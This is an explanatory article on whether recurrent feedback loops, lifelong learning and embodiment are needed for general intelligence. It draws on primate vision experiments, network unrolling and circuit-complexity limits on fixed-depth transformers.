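# Recurrent feedback loops and embodied learning as possible requirements for general intelligence

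## The question and the basic terms

Researchers in artificial intelligence, neuroscience and philosophy have not settled whether a machine could have general intelligence without internal feedback loops, without lifelong learning, or without a body. General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across the range of tasks that people can handle. Human brains have this ability, and they differ in all three respects from standard language models, the technology behind chatbots.

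Signals in a brain travel in loops. The areas that process visual input, for example, also receive signals back from the areas they feed. In a standard language model, signals pass one way through a stack of layers, from input to output. A brain also changes while it works. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, lists learning on timescales from seconds (getting used to a constant noise) through hours (adjusting a movement) to years. According to the report, large language models have only two timescales, a long and expensive training run and then a period of use during which nothing in the network is updated. A child also learns by handling things and dealing with people, whereas a language model gets most of its knowledge from text that people wrote.

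Each of these differences in construction may limit what a system can do, make it more expensive to build, or not matter at all.

### Neurons, weights and tokens

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, for instance one that turns negative sums into zero and leaves other sums unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation. With weights 2 and −1, inputs of 3 and 4 give a sum of 6 − 4 = 2 and an activation of 2, while inputs of 1 and 4 give a sum of −2 and an activation of 0. A layer is a group of neurons that compute in parallel, and its activations become the inputs of the next layer. A network is feedforward if signals never return to an earlier layer.

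A network's activations belong to one calculation and change with every input. Whatever the network keeps from one occasion to the next is stored in its weights. Much of the confusion about whether a language model "learns" during a conversation comes from failing to distinguish weights from activations.

Training is the process that sets the weights. As Kriegeskorte and Golan (2019), in *Neural network models and deep learning*, explain, it starts from random weights and improves them in many small steps. Each step runs some examples through the network, measures the error E, works out how E would change if each weight w changed slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

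w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

For a language model, the examples are pieces of text, cut into tokens. A token is a word or part of a word; Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the error is large when it gave a low probability to the token that came next. Llama 3.1 405B, now an old model, has 405 billion weights, the numbers adjusted in training, and learned from more than 15 trillion tokens. Developers then train the model further on instructions, on human preferences between answers, and on problems with checkable solutions, so recorded text makes up most of the training but no longer all of it. In most deployed models, the weights then stay fixed.

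### One pass through a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer is a fixed stack of layers in which each position in the text can draw on earlier positions. Jurafsky and Martin use the words "So long and thanks for" as an example. If each word is one token, the position of "for" can draw on the four positions before it.

The model first replaces each token, such as *Thanks* or *for*, with its own vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. It looks up the vector in a table learned during training and adds information about the token's position in the text.

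Each layer then makes two additions to every vector. The first comes from attention, which compares a position with itself and with all earlier positions and brings over a weighted mix of what their vectors contain. At *for*, that might include something from *thanks*. The second addition comes from a block of ordinary neurons that works on one position alone, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) sets out in its description of the architecture. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, the vector h at layer ℓ is

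h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feedforward(ℓ).

Because each layer only adds to the vector, later layers can still use what earlier ones put there.

After the last layer, the model turns the final vector at *for* into one score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores s into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

p(i) = e^s(i) / Σ e^s(j).

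In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, *all* gets 0.44 and *the* gets 0.33. The program picks one candidate, say *all*, adds it to the end of the text and starts a new pass from the bottom of the stack, in which *the* gets 0.77.

Within a single pass, information moves up the layers and forward along the text, but never back to an earlier layer. Every token goes through the same number of layers, however hard it is to predict. Information from later layers can return to the first layer only through the chosen token, which is added to the next input. Fellous and colleagues call most current models "purely feedforward and stateless". This describes a single pass well, but it fits less well when a model writes a thousand tokens and conditions each one on all those before it. Researchers disagree about how far this outer loop can substitute for loops inside the network.

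### A loop is a stack of copies

A network is recurrent when its activity feeds back to parts that have already been active, so that its present state depends on its earlier state. A feedforward network has no such feedback, but it can perform the same computation as a recurrent network over any fixed number of steps.

Take three neurons, A, B and C, in a ring. A feeds B with weight 2, B feeds C with weight 3, and C feeds A with weight 0.5. Start with A at 1 and the others at 0, and update all three neurons at once:

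| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Every trip round the ring triples the number. Now build the same thing without a ring. Lay out a row of three neurons for step 0, another row for step 1, and so on, and connect A in each row to B in the next with weight 2, B to C with weight 3, and C to A with weight 0.5. All the connections point forward. The row for step 3 holds 3, 0, 0, exactly as before, because every row performs the calculation that the ring performed at that step. In general, if W is the table of weights and f the neuron's function, a recurrent network run for t steps computes

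h(t) = f(W f(W … f(W h(0)) … )), with W applied t times,

and a feedforward network of t layers, each with the same weights W, computes the identical expression. Engineers call this unrolling. Kriegeskorte and Golan draw it for a network with three hidden neurons, and note that the usual way of training a recurrent network amounts to training its unrolled twin.

The ring has three neurons and three connections however long it runs. Its unrolled version needs a separate copy of the neurons for each step, so 300 steps take 300 layers, and someone has to choose that number in advance.

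Researchers agree that a recurrent network run for a finite time can be unrolled into an equivalent feedforward network, but they disagree about what this implies. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) cites this equivalence in listing the idea that certain tasks require recurrence among the myths of its field, though it acknowledges that the unrolled network may be impractically deep. In *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020), van Bergen and Kriegeskorte argue that it is not enough for the feedforward network to exist in principle, because a recurrent network that fits inside a skull or on a chip may unroll into one that does not. The two papers differ on how much the unrolled network's size matters, which depends on whether the aim is to say what could be computed or to explain why brains have loops.

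### The argument from the brain

Much of the case for loops, lifelong learning and bodies starts from the human example. Fellous and colleagues call humans and animals "proofs by existence" that a body may play a crucial role in general intelligence. They add that the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies, and go on to hypothesise that a body is necessary, though not necessarily sufficient. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, ask what made symphonies and scientific theories possible, and their answer includes embodiment and self-awareness alongside language, invention and complex inference. (Whether a machine with any of these features would be conscious is a separate question.) With X standing for loops, lifelong learning or a body, the common argument is:

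1. Brains are generally intelligent.
2. Brains depend on X for their general intelligence.
3. Nothing else could do X's work at a feasible cost.
4. So general intelligence needs X.

Nobody disputes the first line, but the second is not enough to establish the conclusion. A brain fails within minutes without oxygen, but it does not follow that a general intelligence must breathe, because a computer can run on electricity. The list also leaves out the premise that a machine would need something to do what X does. For example, a brain needs a barrier to keep out toxins in the blood, but a chip does not.

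In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) attributes the underlying difficulty to the fact that human intelligence is the only general intelligence available for study. Bakshi's remedy is a necessity test, which keeps a proposed requirement only if a system without it would fall short of general intelligence across some non-trivial class of domains. This is the right test, but it is hard to apply because it concerns systems that nobody has built.

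To show that brains depend on a feature, researchers have to remove it or study cases where it is missing. For loops in the visual system, van Bergen and Kriegeskorte cite anatomy, the timing of neural responses, and experiments that disturb perception just as returning signals reach a visual area. Anatomy shows only that the loops exist. The disturbance experiments show that some seeing depends on them, but not that general intelligence does. The comparable evidence on lifelong learning comes from people who can no longer form new memories, and the evidence on embodiment comes from people who grew up with limited senses or movement.

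The claim that nothing could replace feedback loops or embodied learning needs evidence about machines. This evidence can be mathematical, such as proofs of what a network of fixed depth cannot compute, or experimental. The experiments need careful controls, because adding loops to a network usually adds weights too, and the extra weights alone might improve the score. *Task-Driven Convolutional Recurrent Models of the Visual System* (2018) compares recurrent vision networks with feedforward ones made wider or deeper until the number of weights roughly matches. It also compares each recurrent network with a copy that runs for only enough steps to use every weight once. The copy has exactly the same number of weights, so any gain from running longer must come from the recurrence. An experiment of this kind can rule out only the substitutes it tests.

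One generally intelligent system without X would refute the claim that X is required for general intelligence. A system that lacks X and is not generally intelligent is much weaker evidence for the claim, because it may fail for some other reason.

### What a requirement could be

The words "at a feasible cost" limit the argument to a practical requirement, meaning that a system could in theory have general intelligence without X but would need an infeasible amount of data, computation or time. Without those words, the argument would be for an in-principle requirement, which no system with general intelligence could lack. If X is neither kind of requirement, it is a feature of brains that other means can replace. For example, brains might have loops simply because animals have limited space, wiring and energy, while a data centre has enough to use the copies instead.

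The claim that general intelligence requires loops in principle is the easiest to refute, at least for tasks of bounded length. A recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps can be unrolled into a feedforward network that repeats the same layers once for each step. Kriegeskorte and Golan also cite an older result that a feedforward network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, given enough neurons. Loops may still be necessary in practice, because the feedforward network may need more neurons than anyone could build or train. These results also don't extend to tasks of unlimited length, because a network of fixed depth cannot add layers as a task gets longer.

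A structure is also distinct from the function it serves. A loop of neurons is a structure, and one of its functions is to reuse earlier results repeatedly, which other structures can also do. *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex* (2016) starts from a deep feedforward image classifier, in which each layer adds to the output of the one before, and forces all the layers to share the same weights. The result is a recurrent network in unrolled form, and it kept most of the original's performance on a standard set of small images. So general intelligence might well require repeated use of earlier results without requiring a loop of neurons. Likewise, changing the weights is one way to keep what was learned, and a body is one way to find out what one's actions do.

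### What counts as general intelligence

The answer also depends on how general intelligence is defined, especially on whether physical skill counts. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching or exceeding "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It weights ten abilities equally and deliberately leaves out motor skill and touch, in order to measure the mind rather than its actuators or sensors. A system with no body could score 100%, but only if it could store new memories, which is one of the ten abilities. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model when the paper appeared, scored zero on that ability and 57% overall. Adopting this definition partly answers the question about lifelong learning before any experiment.

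Other definitions differ in how much weight they give physical ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, judges a system by what it can do and stays neutral on how it does it, so it requires no particular structure. But its list of abilities includes control of a body or robotic actuators, and it holds that a truly robust system should keep learning and retain what it learns. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a middle view, that physical ability makes a system more general but isn't required for generality. *Physical AI* (2026) goes furthest and sets "Physical AGI" as a separate goal, which by definition includes reliable action in the physical world.

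If general intelligence includes physical skill, it clearly requires some kind of body. The harder question is whether a system needs a body to acquire reasoning, common sense and an understanding of cause and effect. Researchers also disagree about what counts as embodiment. Fellous and colleagues include a simulated agent that senses and acts in a simulated environment, while *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) reserves the term for presence in physical space. The same agent could therefore support both Fellous and colleagues' thesis that intelligence needs a body and the 2026 paper's thesis that it does not.

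## Recurrent loops in the brain and what they do

Much of what neuroscientists know about loops in the brain comes from studying vision, often in macaque monkeys. Signals from the eye pass through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to V1, the first visual area of the cortex. From there they go through areas V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex, or IT, where the pattern of activity reveals which object the animal is looking at. This route, called the ventral stream, resembles the stack of layers in a feedforward network, except that it also carries signals sideways and backwards.

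### What the anatomy looks like

The shortest loops connect neurons within one area. Longer ones run between areas, and some leave the cortex for the thalamus and come back. *Multi-scale account of the network structure of macaque visual cortex* describes a computer model that fills gaps in the anatomical data with estimates. In the model, an average neuron gets its inputs from these places:

| Source of the input | Share |
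|---|---|
| The same square millimetre of cortex | 50.1% |
| The rest of the same area | 28.5% |
| Other visual areas | 18.1% |
| Everywhere else, including the thalamus | 3.3% |

Almost four fifths of the inputs come from the neuron's own area. The 18.1% from other visual areas includes both forward and return connections.

*A comprehensive data-driven model of cat primary visual cortex* gives a neuron in the primary visual cortex (V1) about 5,800 synapses, the contacts where it receives signals. It estimates that in some layers as many as half of these come from outside V1, but says nobody has established the exact number.

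O'Reilly, Wyatte and colleagues (2013), in *Recurrent Processing during Object Recognition*, note that almost every area that receives signals from another also sends some back. In the ventral stream, the return connections are about as dense as the forward ones, according to *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*. Forward connections mostly end in layer 4 of the cortex's six layers of cells, whereas return connections usually avoid that layer. The cortex also sends many connections back to the part of the thalamus that sends it signals. Rockland (2022), in *Notes on Visual Cortical Feedback and Feedforward Connections*, argues that forward and return connections ultimately have to be studied together with these thalamic loops, and warns that a detailed wiring diagram for primates may be years away.

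A count of connections does not show what they do. The connections that carry signals from the eyes through the thalamus fall within the last 3.3% in the table, yet vision depends on them. Synapses are also unreliable, and in the cortex about half of incoming signals typically fail to produce a response. A count also leaves out timing. Return connections might act too slowly to help with a quick glance, and might instead direct attention or guide learning. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte reject this view, which they call convenient because it lets researchers keep a feedforward model of recognition and treat the loops as fine adjustment.

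### A delay of 30 milliseconds

The main reason to doubt that recognition needs loops is its speed. Monkeys and people can identify most objects in a single glance of about 200 milliseconds, which seems to leave time for little more than one pass up the ventral stream. In 2019 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested whether one pass is enough.

The team first looked for images that primates recognise easily and a feedforward network gets wrong. They prepared 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and planes, many of them computer-generated and set against unrelated backgrounds. Each image appeared for 100 milliseconds, and the viewer then chose between two objects. Two monkeys and 88 people did the task, as did AlexNet, an eight-layer feedforward network from 2012. On 266 "challenge" images, the monkeys beat AlexNet by at least 1.5 in d′, a measure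 of how well a viewer tells two things apart, where guessing scores 0. On 149 "control" images, the monkeys and the network did about equally well.

The team then recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' IT. They trained a decoder, a simple program that identifies the object from the pattern of activity, for every 10-millisecond slice and noted when decoding accuracy first matched the monkeys'. The median time was 115 milliseconds for control images and 145 for challenge images.

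IT neurons started responding to both sets of images at the same time, so the delay for the challenge images was not caused by their signals reaching IT late. The delay was still about 24 milliseconds after the team equalised contrast and other simple properties of the images, and about 28 milliseconds when the monkeys viewed the images without a task. If each stage of the ventral stream takes 10 to 15 milliseconds, a 30-millisecond delay is long enough for at least two more stages of processing.

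AlexNet's activations accounted for 44% of the explainable variance in IT responses between 90 and 110 milliseconds, but for less than 20% between 150 and 200 milliseconds, when the solutions to many challenge images emerged.

Feedforward networks with more than 20 layers predicted the late responses better than AlexNet and similar networks, by about 6 percentage points, and failed on fewer images. The images they still got wrong took IT even longer to solve. CORnet, which has only four main layers but includes recurrent connections, also improved on AlexNet, and its later passes matched the later brain activity. The team concluded that stacking more layers partly reproduces what the brain does with loops. Even with the 6-point gain, most of the late response remains unexplained.

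Newer recordings cast doubt on the idea that signals first cross the visual cortex in a single pass. *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass* (Anthes, Thorat and colleagues, 2026) analysed activity in the visual areas V4 and IT while two macaques viewed 1,000 photographs from 100 categories. V4 activity at 46 milliseconds helped to predict IT activity at 74 milliseconds, and V4 activity at 80 milliseconds helped to predict IT activity at about 120 milliseconds. The early transfer resembled the first layers of a feedforward vision network, which respond to simple features, and the later one resembled its last layers, whose responses are closer to object categories.

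Changes in IT activity over time also carried information. A decoder that received the average activity over 100 milliseconds identified the correct category 24.6% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. A small recurrent network that received 20 successive snapshots of the activity reached 42.5%. When Anthes and colleagues trained the same network on the average alone, its accuracy was only 25.4%, so the gain came from the sequence rather than the more complex decoder.

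They think recurrent connections probably drive these changes, but their data are correlational. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte point out that real neurons take time to settle, so even a chain of them with no loops would change its activity gradually.

### Interfering with the loops

In *Fast Recurrent Processing via Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, Kar and DiCarlo (2021) tested whether IT depends on return signals. They used a drug to silence parts of the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, while monkeys identified objects. IT's representation of the objects was worse from 150 milliseconds after an image appeared, and the monkeys made more mistakes on the images that take longest to identify. Both the IT activity and the behaviour became more like those of feedforward models. The change in IT suggests that the drug did more than disturb the monkeys' decisions.

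This route may matter when objects are partly hidden. *Dynamic representation of partially occluded objects in primate prefrontal and visual cortex* reports that neurons in the same prefrontal area respond more strongly to partly hidden shapes than to complete ones. Many V4 neurons respond to a shape in two bursts. The second burst starts after the prefrontal response and distinguishes partly hidden shapes better than the first.

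IT also relies on areas outside the ventral stream. In *Posterior Parietal Cortex Drives Inferotemporal Activations During Three-Dimensional Object Vision*, Van Dromme, Premereur and colleagues (2016) silenced a parietal area in a separate visual pathway. This reduced activity in IT and made the monkeys worse at judging depth. Experiments like these are the best evidence that a monkey's recognition depends on signals from outside the ventral stream, but they cannot show whether a system with more stages would need such signals.

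Experiments on people mostly use a gentler method called backward masking, in which a meaningless pattern follows a briefly shown image. In theory, the pattern comes too late to disrupt the image's first pass through the brain but interferes with the feedback signals that follow. When the MIT team tried this on their monkeys, a pattern that came within about 130 milliseconds hurt performance more on challenge images than on control images. At 267 milliseconds, the difference had disappeared.

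*The role of feedback in visual masking and visual processing* finds no strong evidence that masking works through feedback, and attributes it to inhibition between neighbouring neurons as signals travel forward. A mask might also make the brain's signals noisier, which would matter most for images that are already hard to recognise. Masking establishes that recognition depends on activity after a certain moment, but it does not identify the connections that carry this activity.

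*Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* found that the less time people had to see each picture in a fast stream, the earlier their first brain response peaked and the later information about the object's category emerged. This delay is difficult to explain with a single forward pass. The brain seems to take extra time to make up for poor input.

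Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, used masking to study what the later activity adds. They showed 24 pictures of objects to 31 people while recording EEG, which measures electrical activity at the scalp with precise timing, and to 27 people in an fMRI scanner, which shows where activity occurs. A mask followed each picture after either 17 or 600 milliseconds. Decoders could identify the picture in both conditions, but a decoder trained on data from one condition did much worse on data from the other, from about 120 milliseconds onwards and most of all at around 200. Noise alone is unlikely to explain this, because decoders both trained and tested on the early-mask data worked well. The early mask apparently changed the pattern of activity as well as weakening it.

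Xie and colleagues then compared the brain activity with the layers of AlexNet. In the lateral occipital complex, a region of the human brain that responds to objects, activity best matched the fourth of AlexNet's eight layers when the mask came early, and the eighth when it came late. Activity in the first visual areas matched the lower layers in both cases. With more time before the mask, the brain thus seems to move from representing intermediate features to representing something closer to whole objects. The researchers did not test whether these changes determine if a person recognises a given picture. The last layer of a feedforward network also reaches a similar representation without loops, so extra depth could perhaps produce some of the same effect.

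### Fifteen networks and one human task

If loops do something that layers cannot, networks with loops should outperform feedforward networks of the same size, especially on images for which people need extra processing. Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025) tested this in *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*. They took 80 pictures from eight categories, including cats, buses and bananas, and made 16 altered versions of each by covering or deleting parts, adding clutter or scrambling the image. After exclusions, 218 people named the category of pictures shown for 50 milliseconds, with a mask on half of the trials. The mask lowered accuracy on the hard versions but not on the easy ones. People also took longest to answer on the versions where the mask lowered accuracy most, which suggests that those versions need later processing.

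Fifteen networks did the same task, nine with loops and six without. Of the nine, some had loops within a layer, some had connections from higher layers back to lower ones, and some had both. The fifteen networks ranged from 4.5 million to 110 million weights. Maniquet and colleagues made two of the six feedforward networks by adding layers to small ones, so that each had about as many weights as a recurrent counterpart.

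Adding loops to a small network improved it about as much as adding feedforward layers did. Across all fifteen networks, accuracy rose with the number of weights (a correlation of 0.69, where 1 would be perfect), and the correlation was stronger on hard images (0.75) than on easy ones (0.55). Loops made no significant difference when network size was held constant. VGG16, which had 110 million weights and no loops, was the most accurate network by a wide margin.

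Loops did not make the networks' mistakes more like people's either. Maniquet and colleagues compared which categories people and networks mixed up. Among the recurrent networks, larger ones matched people less well (the correlation between size and match was −0.84), while the feedforward networks showed no such decline with size.

Fifteen networks may be too few to reveal a modest benefit from recurrence. The recurrent networks ran for only five steps, and none had been trained on covered or scrambled pictures, which might have made their loops useful. The result also depends on measuring a network's size by its number of weights. A loop uses the same neurons several times, so if size is measured in neurons instead, recurrent networks do improve without getting bigger, as Maniquet and colleagues acknowledge.

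### More layers, or the same neurons again

Recurrent loops might perform computations that adding layers cannot match, or they might let a small, energy-limited brain get the effect of many layers from few neurons. Much of Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte's case for recurrence in vision is about efficiency, although they call it "a fundamentally superior solution", which sounds like the first, stronger claim. A circuit with fewer synapses saves space and energy, and it may also be easier to learn, because an animal has to set its synapses from a small genome and limited experience.

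One recurrent vision network stops when its output probabilities are concentrated enough on one answer. It finishes most images quickly and takes more steps on hard ones. Adjusting the threshold let it roughly match the accuracy of each of three feedforward networks with the same average number of arithmetic operations. It saved hardware, because one network could replace three, but it didn't save computation. Each trip round a loop still uses energy, so the main savings for a brain that reuses its neurons are in tissue, and in energy on easy cases where it can stop early.

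Loops can also reduce accuracy, because small errors can grow as they go round. O'Reilly and colleagues built a recurrent model of the ventral stream that recognised 92.2% of complete objects in new images, while the better of two feedforward versions recognised 94.6%. They argue that the loops are useful when part of an object is hidden and higher areas can help fill in the rest.

For recognition at a glance, the evidence suggests that loops let the brain reuse the same neurons to do the work of extra layers. Deeper feedforward networks matched the brain's late responses better than shallower ones, and feedforward networks of the same size as recurrent networks performed as well. None of these experiments found a kind of image that only a recurrent network could recognise.

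### Predictive coding

Predictive coding is one influential account of what the return signals contain. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (Rao, Sathish and colleagues, 2025), whose first author helped to create the theory, describes it as follows. Connections from higher areas to lower ones carry a prediction of the lower area's activity, and forward connections carry the error, the part of the activity that the prediction missed. The brain uses these errors quickly to correct its current estimate of the outside world, and slowly to adjust its synapses so that later predictions improve.

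Suppose a higher area expects a brightness of 4, the eye reports 10, and both are equally reliable. The best estimate is 7, halfway between them. A simple predictive coding circuit would get there in steps. If r is the current estimate, m the expectation and x the input, each round applies

r ← r + k[(x − r) − (r − m)]

With k = 0.25 and a starting value of 4, r rises to 5.5, then 6.25, then 6.625, approaching 7. In each round, r travels down as the prediction and x − r travels up as the error. In fog, where the input is less reliable, the circuit would give x − r less weight, and r would settle closer to 4.

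A feedforward network could compute (4 + 10)/2 in one step. There is usually no such shortcut in a system with many levels, where each estimate depends on the others. Repeated correction is a natural method there, and either a loop or its unrolled version could carry it out.

Rao and colleagues cite evidence of neurons in visual and auditory cortex that signal predictions or errors. They also cite recordings from monkeys' face-processing areas, in which a strong early response in higher areas preceded reduced activity in lower ones, as if a prediction had cancelled part of the input. Other feedback seems to increase activity. In the work on covered shapes, a model in which prefrontal signals strengthen V4's responses reproduced the V4 recordings. Predictive coding can accommodate this strengthening because it includes neurons that hold estimates as well as neurons that signal errors, but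 that flexibility makes the theory harder to refute.

Language models also learn by prediction, but Rao and colleagues note that these models look back at earlier tokens instead of storing the past in recurrent activity.

### From a glance to a chain of reasoning

These experiments test object recognition, mostly within a third of a second, rather than reasoning, and they may well understate how much reasoning depends on reuse. A delay of 30 milliseconds corresponds to two or three extra stages, and engineers can easily add a few layers to a network. But long division takes many steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and longer numbers take more steps, while a network has a fixed number of layers.

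The intermediate results also have to stay available, and recurrence may help with this. In their work on vision, Xie and colleagues found that representations lasted longer when processing was undisturbed, and they suggest that recurrence helps keep information ready for decisions.

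## What a network without loops cannot compute

The usual method of solving a problem, such as long division, may take more steps than the problem requires. The relevant limit for a network is the problem's serial depth, the smallest number of steps that must be done in order because each depends on the result of the one before. A wide network can do millions of calculations at once, but it cannot do more steps in a row than its layers allow.

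### Sixteen bits and five cups

The parity of a row of bits is 1 if the row contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. A loop can compute it with one stored bit that starts at 0 and flips whenever a 1 arrives, so 16 bits take 16 steps. A feedforward network can work as a tree instead. It compares the bits in pairs, outputs 1 for a pair that differs and 0 for a pair that matches, and then does the same with the results:

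| Layer | Values |
|---|---|
| Input | 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 |
| 1 | 1 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 |
| 2 | 1 1 1 1 |
| 3 | 0 0 |
| 4 | 0 |

The row contains eight 1s, so 0 is correct. The tree needs 4 layers, and doubling the length of the row adds only one more. In general, n bits take log₂ n layers, so a million bits take 20.

Suppose five cups stand in a row, A to E, and someone swaps them two at a time. Swapping the first two places and then the second and third turns ABCDE into BCADE. The same two swaps in the opposite order give CABDE. The order of the swaps therefore affects the result, unlike in parity, where only the number of 1s matters.

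A tree still works here, because two successive swaps combine into a single rearrangement of the five places, two rearrangements combine into another, and only 120 rearrangements are possible. Sixteen swaps again take 4 levels, and a million take 20. But nobody has found a method whose depth stays the same however many swaps there are.

This difficulty first arises with five cups. With four or fewer, the problem splits into a few stages, and order does not matter within each stage, so counting is enough. The rearrangements of five cups cannot be split this way, so mathematicians call them a non-solvable group.

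### The class TC0

Computer scientists use a class of problems called TC0 to describe what a fixed number of layers can compute. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) defines TC0 using circuits made of simple gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its single input. A problem belongs to TC0 if such circuits can solve it with the same number of layers at every input length, while the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of that length.

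Parity belongs to TC0, because majority gates can count. One stage of the circuit tests whether the row has at least one 1, at least two, at least three and so on. The next stage combines these results to detect exactly one 1, exactly three, and so on through the odd numbers. An OR gate then outputs 1 if any of these counts matches. A million bits need more gates than 16 bits but the same number of stages, so parity, the standard example of step-by-step updating, does not need depth that grows with the input.

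The central theorem about transformers is that one with a fixed number of layers and limited precision can solve only problems in TC0 if it writes no intermediate text. Limited precision means that the number of bits per number grows only logarithmically with the input's length. The proof, as Kolaitis and Sengupta outline it, replaces each part of each layer with a small circuit and joins these circuits. Attention takes averages over many positions, which requires majority gates. Because the number of layers is fixed, the depth of the whole circuit is fixed too.

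TC0 is the exact limit for a slightly idealised transformer whose input is followed by enough blank tokens, which act as extra working space. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that such a transformer can solve every problem in TC0.

The conclusion that a fixed-depth transformer cannot follow five cups depends on the further assumption that TC0 leaves out some problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes this assumption as widely believed but unproved, and lists combining elements of certain non-solvable groups among the problems that might confirm it. If the assumption is false, some fixed-depth circuit can follow the cups through any number of swaps. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, it is not even known whether TC0 contains every problem that an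 ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual definition of a feasible computation.

Proving that a problem lies outside TC0 has been extremely difficult. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026) notes that strong limits have not been proved even for three-layer TC0 circuits. In November 2026, AI systems proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Lance Fortnow's post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, calls this the year's most important result in the field so far, but says that it provides no technique for separating the traditional classes. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, is more optimistic and now expects a proof of P ≠ NP before long. Such a proof would show that some problems lie outside TC0, but not whether the five-cups problem is one of them, because that problem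 is far easier than those at stake in P versus NP.

### How the state climbs through the layers

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, argue that transformers are badly suited to state tracking, which means keeping an up-to-date record of something that changes with each new input. Their argument runs as follows:

1. State tracking computes each state from the previous state and the new input: s(t) = f(s(t−1), x(t)).
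2. In a feedforward network, a result that depends on an earlier result has to sit in a higher layer.
3. So each update pushes the state at least one layer up.
4. Lower layers at later positions in the text cannot use a state that sits above them.
5. After enough updates the state reaches the top layer, and there is no room for another.

The main example is a short story about a man called Fred, who takes the day off work, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. A user asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, whether Fred should wear boots or sandals there, and it gave advice suited to a river bank. The user then asked whether Fred was likely to find a cash machine at this bank, and the model answered that it was highly likely.

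Mozer and colleagues explain the reversal with an earlier study of another model, Gemma2-9B. The vector for "bank" mixed the two meanings in the lower layers and came to represent the river meaning only in the higher layers. If the meaning becomes clear at layer six, then when the model reaches the words about a cash machine, layers one to five can use only the ambiguous version of "bank". The familiar link between banks and cash machines can then affect the model's processing before the correct meaning is available.

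This is a plausible account of how one layer's result can come too late for another, but it does not fully explain the conversation. The model's first answer contained the words "river bank", and that answer was part of the input by the second question, so even the lowest layer could use it. Mozer and colleagues also acknowledge that newer and more powerful models are much less prone to the error.

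They report a similar problem in a guessing game. Gemini 3, in its fast mode, had to pick a number between 1 and 100 and answer whether it was higher or lower than each guess. It answered that the number was lower than 60, lower than 41 and higher than 70. The version that writes out its reasoning before answering picked 42, then answered "lower" when the user guessed 42. Again, the text contained all the information the model needed, and comparing a guess with a number written a few lines earlier takes very few layers. In this game the models used available information unreliably, which is a different fault from having too few layers.

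### Ways round the limit

The third line of the argument is weak because an update has to push the state up a layer only if the network applies the updates one at a time, and the tree for the cups does not. Mozer and colleagues make the same point and cite another theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal. For an input of length n, a transformer with a number of layers proportional to log n can recognise any regular language, meaning any pattern that a machine with a fixed number of states can check. With the same depth, it can also work out which points in a graph of n points are connected. If the usual conjectures hold, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve all these problems at every length.

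The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, but real inputs have a maximum length, so the theorems do not show that any particular model is too shallow for the inputs it receives. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a model's maximum input. A tree over that many updates has 18 levels. A transformer may need more than one layer for each level, but large models have dozens of layers.

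A tree works well only when the combined effect of many updates is compact enough to write down. Two rearrangements of five cups always combine into one of the same 120 possible rearrangements. A hundred on-off switches, however, have 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, about 10³⁰. If each update can change any switch depending on all the others, a general table of the combined effect needs an entry for every setting. Taking the steps in order may then be the only option. If the switches don't affect one another, the network can follow each one separately. Mozer and colleagues give this as one reason for the success of transformers, which can, for instance, track the locations of two people independently. The depth limit is therefore most serious for long processes with many interacting parts, such as running a complicated computer program.

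Transformers can also look back at earlier input. In the 1990s, researchers tested recurrent networks on the latch problem, in which a network must remember one bit from early in a sequence over a long gap. Training often failed because the network had to learn to preserve the bit through every step in between. A transformer can retrieve the bit from its place in the input. The same method answers many everyday questions about a changing situation. If a story says where the keys are each time someone moves them, the latest mention gives the answer. If the story says only that two people swapped whatever they were holding, the reader has to go further back and combine events.

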